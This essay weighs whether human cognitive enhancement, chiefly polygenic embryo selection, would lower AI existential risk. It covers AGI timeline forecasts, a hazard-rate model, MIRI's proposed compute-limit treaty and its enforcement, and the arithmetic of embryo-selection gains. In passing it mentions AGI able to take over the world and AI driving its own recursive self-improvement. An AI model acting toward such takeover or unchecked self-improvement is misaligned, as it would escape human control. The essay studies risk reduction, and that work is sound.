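Nobody has measured *f* for either field, and AI development doesn't have a single value of *f*. Benson-Tilsen divides AI development into two kinds of work. Companies use huge training runs to scale up ideas that already work, which takes money, chips and electricity. Theorists look for new ideas about how minds could work, and may need only an ordinary computer and people to argue with. Bostrom's argument fits the training runs quite well, but theory, like alignment, is held back by the need for difficult new ideas, so enhancement should speed it up a great deal.

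Theory may also appeal to enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen suspects that very smart people like technical, ambitious work that is full of puzzles and can be done alone. Small groups of theorists who now work separately might also start combining their results if they could follow one another's ideas. AI development has far more of these groups than alignment does.

This complicates the plan to halt AI development while enhanced people solve alignment. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips, power supply and heat, but they would struggle to find a theorist with a laptop, or even to define which theories to ban. Enhanced theorists could spend the halt working out how to build AGI with less hardware, which would make the halt harder to enforce each year.

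Alignment may also benefit less from extra people than AI development does. In AI development, someone with a new training method can try it on many existing designs, see immediately whether it works and pass it on to other teams. In alignment, progress often consists of learning why a whole family of solutions can't work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that several broad strategies can't settle it, and anyone who hasn't learned those results is likely to waste years on an approach that can't work. A hundred newcomers to such a field will mostly repeat one another's mistakes. Benson-Tilsen isn't sure the history of P versus NP fits this description, but the point about alignment doesn't depend on it.

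It follows that a few extraordinary people would help alignment most, while large numbers of fairly smart people can also contribute to AI development. Weak enhancement across a population would then help AI development more than alignment. It might still reduce risk by improving public decisions about AI, as supporters hope, but only if those improvements made up for the faster AI progress.

Financial incentives also favor AI development over safety work. AI companies offer high salaries and prestige, and people keep joining them despite years of public warnings about extinction. Enhanced children will grow up to hear the same warnings and receive the same job offers, and the companies may recruit them deliberately. The benefits of alignment work are mainly long-term and shared by everyone, and markets reward such work least. Companies might also speed up AI development for fear that enhanced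 people would overtake them or persuade governments to stop them.

Regulation would probably gain least from enhancement. Campaigners and officials already know most of what they need to say about the danger, but they lack the time to tell enough people, and those people need time to take it in and agree on what to do. Most of those people are already alive and won't be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen also worries about a tipping point, as with tax evasion and pirated films, where regulators who fall far enough behind lose control altogether. Countries quarrelling over enhancement would find it harder to agree on rules for AI.

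Benson-Tilsen wrote this list as a deliberate attempt to argue against enhancement and doesn't believe every item as stated, though some gave "real pause". In *New cause area*, a 2026 appeal for funding, Benson-Tilsen's answer to whether enhancement helps with existential risk is "I think so", followed by "But I'm not sure".

The argument about money and careers is the most convincing, because anyone can see where talented people go now. The claims about how alignment ideas combine are harder to judge, because most of the research they describe hasn't been done yet. But even if Bostrom is right that an hour of clear thinking is worth more in alignment than in AI development, the total effect also depends on how many hours go to each. If nine in ten enhanced people who work on AI choose to make it more powerful, an hour of alignment work has to be worth nine times as much as an hour of development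 to balance them out. Advocates of enhancement therefore need a plan for what enhanced people will work on as well as a method for enhancing them.

### Faster growth

Muehlhauser also expected any powerful enhancement method to spread widely and speed up science and the economy as a whole, not only AI research. He thought this and the shortage of philosophical skill mattered more than the other considerations he listed. Because he leaned towards favouring slower growth, he counted the speed-up against enhancement.

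Yudkowsky had argued that economic growth raises the risk. One reason to think so is that a richer world can hire more people and buy more computers, which helps AI development more than it helps safety work that people have to think through step by step. Other writers replied that growth lowers the risk. One of Muehlhauser's readers had held a similar view strongly enough that it affected a vote in 2012, but a year later admitted to having no clue whether growth was good for the far future. The effect of growth on AI risk seems too uncertain to decide the case against enhancement, but this uncertainty also means that general scientific progress is not automatically a point in favour.

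### Capability without conscience

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a broader version of the worry in 2008. They feared what a few malicious people might do with the science that smarter people would produce. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, sets out their argument as five claims before attacking it. In brief, they are:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
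2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people.
3. In a population of billions, some people will want to do this unless nearly everyone is morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is impossible now and unlikely soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem, until moral enhancement works.

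By moral enhancement they mean drugs, gene therapy or other biological methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Harris thinks the opening claim is plainly false. In 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, and so may have saved them all within minutes. Vaccination saves far more lives. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply that people can rescue others only when there is an emergency. Almost any driver could kill people today by driving into a crowd, but few people ever get the chance to save as many lives. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

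Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument, and it also applies to AI, which they include in a list of technologies that could destroy life on Earth. Safety has to hold in every laboratory every year, because a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose five groups are able to build a dangerous AI, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. If smarter staff raised the number of capable groups to twenty, the chance would rise to 33%. To bring it back to 10%, each group would have to cut its annual risk from 2% to 0.5%.

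Harris is more persuasive about who causes disasters. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have global village idiots, and that an incompetent person could do as much damage as a wicked one. Incompetence fits the AI case better than malice does. The people Yudkowsky fears most are not trying to kill anyone, and a kinder researcher who wrongly believed a design was safe would still switch it on. More altruism would help with greed and recklessness, but preventing honest mistakes requires better judgement, which cognitive enhancement might provide.

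Harris also objects that while people wait for moral enhancement, which may never work, others die of diseases that faster science might have cured. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that moral enhancement itself needs a lot of new science, so delaying cognitive enhancement would delay moral enhancement too. She also argues that doing without enhancement could itself threaten human survival. Her main example is climate change. Brighter engineers might find a way to reverse it, and brighter politicians might adopt their solution.

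Persson and Savulescu deny ever asking anyone to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the extra scientific ability going into research on moral enhancement. They think technological progress has probably been for the worse overall since the invention of weapons that could end life on Earth, and will remain so until people can handle such power responsibly. But because nobody can uninvent those weapons, they don't think stopping progress now would make people safe.

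Another reply is that cognitive and moral enhancement can't be separated so neatly. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, describe a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics until he knows more facts than almost anyone, while his relationships fall apart and he can no longer make everyday decisions. Derek's mind is clearly not flourishing, so they argue that cognitive enhancement should aim at wisdom as well as knowledge, and they regard wisdom as partly a moral good.

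Enhancing wisdom along with intelligence may be the right goal, but the available methods don't target it. Someone who selects embryos for predicted IQ also gets whatever traits go along with IQ, and those may not include wisdom. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares the danger to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Neither side of this debate tried to measure whether a higher IQ brings some of that self-control with it.

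### Restricted or open access

One obvious answer is to enhance only alignment researchers. In the illustrative race above, if they think twice as fast and no one else changes, alignment takes 18 years and AI development still takes 20. Alignment finishes first regardless of how much of AI development depends on thinking. Its researchers need to think only about 1.7 times as fast for both to finish at the same time.

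Muehlhauser considered keeping an enhancement technique secret so that only safety researchers, and perhaps their supporters, could use it, but thought this looked "awfully hard". He could imagine an exception if a powerful technique also carried a 10% chance of cancer, since a few people devoted to building safe AI might accept the risk while most AI developers refused. Relying on the treatment being dangerous is not very attractive, though, and would stop working once someone made the treatment safer.

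In reply to Persson and Savulescu, Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* proposes an open, regulated system for deciding who gets cognitive enhancement. Scientists trying to develop moral enhancement would get cognitive enhancement first. Once they had found a safe and effective method, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement too. A version for AI would start with alignment researchers. It might work for a drug or an implant, which doctors can prescribe to an adult with a known job, but it would not work for embryos, because nobody knows what career a child will choose. Researchers also change employers, and what they discover about controlling AI may help someone else build it.

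Benson-Tilsen argues for open access partly on practical grounds. Embryo screening already has medical uses, so society has a strong interest in making the technology available to everyone, and trying to reserve part of it for a chosen group would rightly cause conflict. If one country kept enhancement to itself, other governments might pursue AGI more urgently to avoid falling behind.

A small enhanced group would also be a risk. Its members might form a close community, share the same mistakes and stop correcting one another. They might be so used to being the cleverest people in the room that they trust their own judgement about when to break the rules, and they might persuade everyone else to let them build AGI. The first people to use a risky new method may also be unusually reckless, or have unusually reckless parents.

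Restricting access to enhancement would favor safety work over AI development more than open access would, but restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power. Anyone judging the proposal should therefore assume open access, at least for embryo methods, even though this makes it harder for safety work to outpace AI development. Benson-Tilsen accepts that assumption because the case for enhancement is stronger if it lowers the risk even when everyone can have it.

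### Would abundance remove the motive?

Enhancement might help even if it never sped up alignment. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that if science and medicine were advancing very quickly, there would be far less reason to rush towards superhuman AI. By this argument, an enhanced biologist who cured dementia would weaken the case for building it, even if they never worked on alignment or thought about AI.

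It is doubtful that enhancing human intelligence would weaken the motives of the people who build AI. Critics point out that companies are pursuing AGI because they think they can build it, and because they expect it to arrive sooner, cost less and work longer hours than very clever people would, not because they fear a shortage of such people in a few decades. Similarly, a government that fears a rival's AI won't feel safer because enhancement has improved its own hospitals.

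The argument works better for voters and governments that are deciding whether to keep a halt in force. A long halt delays whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for the sick and the poor, but enhanced scientists would deliver some of those benefits anyway. A dying patient has a strong reason to oppose a thirty-year ban on technology that might lead to a cure, but less reason if human researchers are likely to find one in five years.

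Delaying superintelligence would prolong exposure to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. McAleese combines estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from engineered pandemics and other new technologies, apart from AI, at about 8%. Ord's figure for AI is 10%. These are rough guesses, but if they are close to right, a world that waits for decades would face considerable risk from other technologies in the meantime. Enhanced people could make waiting safer by developing better vaccines and detecting outbreaks sooner, but they could also invent new pathogens, as Persson and Savulescu fear.

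Abundance would therefore help most if a halt were already in place and people were growing tired of it. Without a halt, the cures would have to come early enough and be impressive enough to change minds while companies were still competing to build AGI.

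## Could enhancement arrive in time?

The most common objection to enhancement as a safeguard is that it would take too long. A child born at the end of 2026 will turn 15 in 2041 and 25 in 2051. Carl Friedrich Gauss made a famous discovery in geometry at 18, but most researchers spend their early twenties learning what others already know. No method of strong enhancement exists yet. If scientists had one ready in eight years, which would be fast, the first enhanced children would be born around 2035 and begin useful research between 2050 and 2060.

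Benson-Tilsen accepts this arithmetic and concedes that germline methods would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be very sure it will come that soon and that enhancement is worth pursuing even if it probably will.

### How fast AI is moving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach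 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

A horizon of a working year would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so they work more slowly than an experienced employee would.

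The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. One kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

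Naam (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the popular extrapolations imply. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stays at a factor of 40, AI's performance on real work will trail the benchmark by about 19 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer. Even a ten-year delay would still bring AGI before most enhanced children had finished school.

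AI is weakest at judgement, which is what supporters of enhancement most want from people. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by about two decades. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). His co-founder Shane Legg said in November that the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 was better than even, and provisionally put it at 65%. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gives a much later median date of 2050, according to a Korean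 comparison of AI forecasts (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

Forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform top experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match what ordinary people can do. LEAP also surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before the most striking results of the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most recent forecasts had predicted progress that was too slow. But the people giving the shortest estimates run an AI company, and nobody knows whether the recent pace will last.

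### The case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen thinks no one should be more than about 80% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. AGI here means a system that can learn and think in new areas well enough to improve itself and probably take over the world. On this view, today's AI is impressive mainly because it has absorbed a vast amount of human work and copies the results of people's original thinking. It still needs far more examples than a person does to learn something, and it rarely comes up with good new concepts. Rapid progress in copying is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found the ideas needed for AGI.

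This explanation looks weaker after 2026, because AI has proved famous open problems and could not have copied proofs that nobody had written. Mathematics may still be a special case. Developers can train a model by letting it try many times and rewarding the attempts that a computer confirms are correct, but this works much less well where success is hard to define or slow to appear. METR's results on judgement are consistent with this. Benson-Tilsen can therefore still doubt that current methods lead all the way to AGI, even though they can do more than copy.

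The other half of the case is about AI that speeds up AI research. Benson-Tilsen expects little speed-up in the research that matters most, because a shortage of programmers isn't what holds it back. The best evidence against this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

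Outsiders can't fully check this result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. If the finding is right, AI already helps Anthropic's researchers a great deal with their current work. But the finding doesn't show whether they will need an idea that neither they nor their models have had. If they do, working twice as fast on existing methods might only mean they reach the limits of those methods sooner.

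It is therefore reasonable to doubt that AGI will come within 15 years, but much harder to be confident that it won't. Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement does not depend on such confidence.

### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen uses a simple model to show why. Suppose AGI has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in any year in which it has not arrived already. This chance is called the hazard rate. Suppose also that AGI will be fatal unless someone has found a solution first, and that enhancement will bring a solution in year 50. The chance of reaching year 50 without AGI is (1 − *h*)^50. If extra effort brings the solution forward to year 40, the chance of surviving until then is (1 − *h*)^40. The extra effort therefore reduces the risk by

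(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50,

which is the chance that AGI would have arrived between the two dates.

| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |
| 30% for five years, then 3% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.5 points |

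If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years, but bringing the solution forward still reduces risk by about five percentage points. At 10% a year the reduction is about one point, and at 20% it is almost zero. The 10% rate implies roughly an 80% chance of AGI within 15 years, a level of confidence that Benson-Tilsen considers excessive.

The last row represents the view that current methods will either produce AGI soon or stall. On this view, AGI has an 83% chance of arriving in the first five years, and in those cases bringing the solution forward doesn't reduce the risk. In the other 17%, it reduces the risk by about nine points, so the average reduction across all cases is 1.5 points.

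The value of the ten years depends heavily on the forecast. LEAP's median of 2050 corresponds to a yearly chance of AGI of nearly 3%, which makes the ten years worth about eight points. If Hassabis's two to three years is also a median, the yearly chance is about 24% and the ten years are worth nothing. Someone who gives the two views equal weight should average the benefits, which gives about four points. Averaging the yearly chances first would wrongly reduce this to about a quarter of a point, because nearly all the value comes from the possibility that AGI takes a long time to arrive. Someone can therefore think AGI will probably come soon and still see a good case for enhancement.

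The model's biggest assumption is that enhanced people would solve alignment or keep AGI from being built. If there is only a one in five chance that they would, the five points become one. The model also assumes that AGI always causes a catastrophe if alignment is unsolved. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% instead, the one point becomes a tenth of a point. With eight billion people alive, even that is equivalent to saving about eight million lives on average, so supporters can reasonably say that small percentages matter. But small percentages also matter for other ways to reduce the risk, so a fair comparison would be based on how much each reduces it per dollar.

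Benson-Tilsen answers that hardly anyone works on enhancement. Thousands of people already work on AI safety, so one more might make little difference, while the third person to work seriously on speeding up enhancement might make a lot. That is a good reason to expect the first few million dollars to be well spent, but it isn't evidence that any amount of money could gain ten years. The model also leaves out the possibility that enhanced people will raise *h* by working for AI companies.

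### Would enhancing adults be quicker?

Enhancing people who are already researchers would avoid the wait. Benson-Tilsen would welcome this and would probably drop germline work to join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but doubts that adult methods would be faster without such a project.

Data is easier to gather for genetic enhancement than for brain implants. Geneticists can study living people to learn which variants are associated with higher intelligence. Researchers testing a new implant have to wait perhaps a year to see what it does, and then have a result from only one volunteer. Volunteers also get better at IQ tests with practice, and may need years to learn to use a new ability. Animal tests can show whether an implant is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy.

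Adult brains are harder to change than children's. They have lost many of the connections that a child's brain can still rearrange, along with the developmental processes that help a growing brain adjust to something unusual. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it difficult to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes to enough of the brain. Each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes might take several years of research, and a method with a large effect might need several.

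Embryo enhancement also has the advantage in money and demand. Parents already use IVF, and many would pay to protect a child from disease with much the same technology. Few healthy adults want brain surgery. Benson-Tilsen wants to enhance large numbers of people partly because intelligence may not be enough. If wisdom is too hard to engineer, the best hope is to enhance so many people that some of them also happen to be wise.

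These are good reasons to expect adult enhancement to be slow, but it doesn't have to be fast to produce enhanced adults sooner than embryo enhancement would. If a germline method takes eight years to develop and the children take 20 years to grow up, an adult method could take 27 years and still come first. The adults would already know their field. Researchers could also correct a disappointing adult method after a year or two, whereas they might not discover for a decade that a germline method was disappointing, and each improved version would need another generation.

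Benson-Tilsen replies that the natural variation among billions of people makes such a full trial unnecessary. This argument is more convincing for small gains than for gains that would put people far beyond anyone who has ever lived. The main difficulty for adult methods is that nobody knows of one likely to produce a large gain, so developing one could take 15 years or never succeed.

### Could AI speed up the biology?

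AI might shorten the wait by doing some of the research. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun off in 2021 to design drugs with AI. It has raised about $2.7 billion, and says its latest system is more than twice as accurate as DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to potential drugs in the hardest cases. But in October 2026 its drugs had not yet reached human trials, according to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company hoped to begin its first human trial by the end of the year. AI has made designing molecules much faster, but researchers still have to test what those molecules do in people.

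Children enhanced by a germline method would need about 20 years to grow up, and AI couldn't shorten that. If AI cut the method's development from eight years to one, the total wait would fall only from 28 years to 21. A baby born now would still be too young to work as a researcher in 2035. AI could speed up adult methods more, since nearly all of their delay is research. It might suggest better drugs, design implants or predict which combinations of changes are worth trying.

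But the same AI would probably speed up AI development even more, because programmers can test a new training method in days, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. An AI capable of shortening the biological research by decades might also be able to build its own successor. To gain time, people would need either AI that was very good at biology but could do little AI research, or rules that stopped anyone from using it for AI research, and such rules would require a halt to AI development.

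### Why MIRI wants a halt first

MIRI's leaders agree with the critics about timing. *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that enhanced people would come too late to prevent a disaster in 2028 or 2032. Even if today's AI helped biologists produce enhanced people quickly, those people would probably be unable to design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of a race. A large group of them would need years or decades to do it, so MIRI's leaders want to shut down the companies building advanced AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who dislike enhancement can still support a shutdown and argue about enhancement later.

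The hazard-rate model supports their priorities. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, humanity has a 13% chance of reaching year 40 without it. A halt that cut the yearly chance to 1% would raise this to 67%. That gain of 54 percentage points is about ten times the gain from bringing the solution forward by ten years.

If AGI eventually becomes so cheap or easy to build that no government can prevent it, a halt only postpones the problem unless people use the time to find a lasting solution. Benson-Tilsen sees enhancement as one answer to "We pause, and then what?" In the model, getting the solution a year sooner helps exactly as much as extending the halt by a year.

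MIRI's technical governance team has written a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that anyone could use to train a model:

- Nobody could use more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
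- Smaller projects would need no permission.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computing power as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing AI for safe purposes. The treaty would ban research into better algorithms, because these would let developers do more with the same computing power.

To enforce the limits, governments would track new chips from the factory, find existing ones through power use, informants and inspections, and monitor how they were used. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for roughly two to five years to reach the upper limit, so anyone hiding that few could break the treaty only slowly.

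Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last decades. The enhancement plan would require a halt of at least three decades. If it began in 2030, the first germline-enhanced researchers started work in the mid-2050s and they needed ten years to solve alignment, the halt would have to last until about 2065. To have even a 50% chance of lasting those 35 years, its chance of failing in any one year would have to be below 2%. It would have to survive several changes of government in every major country, while computers presumably became cheaper. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be sufficient if countries adopted it now, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

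They also admit that under the treaty, people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and strict monitoring could help authoritarian governments. The political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Three milder proposals would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models. Neither the Sanders and Casar bill nor any of these proposals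 has become law.

An American law would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Those delays might help safety researchers, but they would be too short for a plan that depends on children growing up.

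### How a halt could backfire

*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a halt could make matters worse. A ban might stop careful companies while an underground laboratory continued. Companies that saw a ban coming might rush to finish before it took effect. Because safety research overlaps with capabilities research, a ban on publishing capabilities research could also damage safety research. These dangers matter more to someone who thinks AI is risky but survivable than to someone who is certain that the present race will kill everyone, and who therefore has much less to lose.

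A defender of the halt replied in the comments that secret projects are easier to run now, when there are few controls, and that a good treaty would deprive them of chips and staff. The defender accepted that companies might rush before a ban, but argued that they would rush anyway once they thought they were close to superintelligence, and that their systems would be more dangerous by then. The defender added that the threat of a ban might make some companies more careful, because they would want to show that they could regulate themselves.

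Both sides eventually agreed that much depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. The post's author expected that a few people could build it with modest hardware, partly because an underground group could use freely available models as research assistants. In that case, a ban would mostly stop those who obey the law. AI progress since then makes this worry more serious, and a halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up would give such a group decades to succeed.

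The halt would make safety research harder for the enhanced researchers, who would begin work after 20 or 30 years in which nobody had legally trained a more powerful model. They would have to rely on old systems and theory, or get permission to experiment with new systems. The defender of the halt suggests restricting the most sensitive work to approved scientists in secure laboratories, as governments do with nuclear weapons research. Those scientists could share results with one another, but far fewer people could check their work.

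## What genetics predicts

Every timetable for producing enhanced researchers assumes that it can be done. Most of the evidence for this comes from population genetics, which has linked thousands of small differences in people's DNA to slightly higher or lower test scores. Parents who use IVF can already use these links to choose among their embryos, but this adds only a few points to a child's IQ. Supporters want gains of 50 points or more, which would require laboratory techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans and would produce genomes unlike any that researchers have studied.

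### How a polygenic score works

Human DNA has about three billion letters, and most of them are the same in everyone. Geneticists look at places where a single letter commonly varies, which they call SNPs. In a genome-wide association study, they read hundreds of thousands of SNPs in a large group of people who have also taken a cognitive test, then check for each SNP whether people with one version score higher on average than people with the other. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical effect of one variant at less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or about 0.15 IQ points.

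A polygenic score adds up these effects. Everyone has two copies of nearly all their DNA, one from each parent. Suppose one variant raises IQ by 0.1 points per copy, a second raises it by 0.05 and a third lowers it by 0.08. Somebody with two copies of the first variant and one each of the others would score 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.17 points higher than somebody with none of them. Real scores are calculated the same way, but with thousands of variants or more.

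Researchers usually rate a score by its *R*², the share of the variation in a trait that it predicts. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) cites an *R*² of about 5% for intelligence, from studies of some 300,000 people, and about 25% for height. It attributes 60 to 80% of the variation in IQ to genes, so the scores for intelligence miss most of the genetic influence. One reason is that the scores use only common variants, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

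### Siblings and strangers

Genetic scores predict differences in test results less accurately between siblings than between strangers. Some of their accuracy with strangers comes from differences in people's surroundings rather than from the effects of their own genes on the brain. For example, a variant may be more common in a part of the country with good schools, or parents who carry it may both pass it on and read to their children more. Siblings have the same ancestry and the same parents, so these advantages cancel out when researchers compare them. The comparison is close to a randomized experiment, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child receives.

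A couple's embryos are all siblings, so what matters to the couple is how well a genetic score predicts differences between siblings. In 2026 researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings who had taken a reasoning test lasting a few minutes. The score's correlation with the test was 0.41 among people in general (an *R*² of 16%) and 0.36 between siblings. Such a short test measures ability imprecisely, which lowers the correlation, and correcting for this raised the sibling figure to about 0.45. Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) quotes that result and predicts that such findings will hold up.

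Herasight kept its method of building the score secret, so outsiders can't verify how well it predicts, and one of the journal's three reviewers wanted to reject the paper for that reason. The researchers did repeat their analysis with a score built from public data and reached similar conclusions. But Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) independently compared siblings and found that scores lost more of their predictive power within families than Herasight's did. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which looks at breast cancer, warns that disease scores also work less well among relatives and that nobody has fully tested them on embryos.

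Scores also work best for people whose ancestry is similar to that of the participants in the original studies, who were mostly European. Herasight's score kept only about two thirds of its effect among African Americans.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

If a couple implants the embryo with the highest score instead of one picked at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

gain = *i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

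Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *i*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 15 converts standard deviations to IQ points. *R*² is halved because the variance of scores among full siblings is half that among unrelated people.

For ten embryos, *i* is 1.54. With an *R*² of 12%, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.06, or about 5.7 points. With an *R*² of 5%, it is about 3.7 points.

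| Embryos | *R*² = 5% | *R*² = 12% | *R*² = 20% | *R*² = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because each extra embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far. A more accurate genetic score would increase the gain more.

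Karavani and colleagues tested the theory by simulation. They randomly paired the DNA of 919 young Greek men and generated ten virtual embryos for each of 500 pairs. When the genetic score predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ, the embryo with the highest score was about three IQ points above the average of its siblings. With five embryos, the usual yield of an IVF cycle, the advantage was about 2.5 points.

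Earlier writers gave much larger figures because they assumed much better scores. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated a gain of about 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. This matches the last column, so they were in effect assuming that geneticists have found nearly all the variants that matter. Even so, in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper*, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated an upper limit of about nine points if common variants explain 33% of the variation.

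Herasight's sibling correlation of 0.36 gives an *R*² of about 13%, which the formula converts to a gain of just under six points. The corrected correlation of 0.45 gives about seven. Critics think this is close to the limit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* treats about six points from ten embryos as an upper bound, and compares that with the eight points a person's score may change between two sittings of a test.

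These are averages, and no couple can count on getting them. Karavani and colleagues work through a case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that predicts 15% of the variation. The selected child's IQ would most likely be about 106, with a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of being below average. Among 28 real families with about ten adult children each, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families.

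Many couples would gain less than the formula suggests. Older women produce fewer viable embryos, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Parents who also want to avoid heart disease and schizophrenia can't always choose the embryo with the best score for IQ.

### A small shift and the far tail

Raising a group's mean IQ by a few points changes the ends of the bell curve much more than the middle. If the mean rises from 100 to 105 and the spread stays the same, the share above 145 goes from about 0.13% to 0.38%, nearly three times as many. The share above 160 rises almost fourfold, from about one in 32,000 to one in 8,000.

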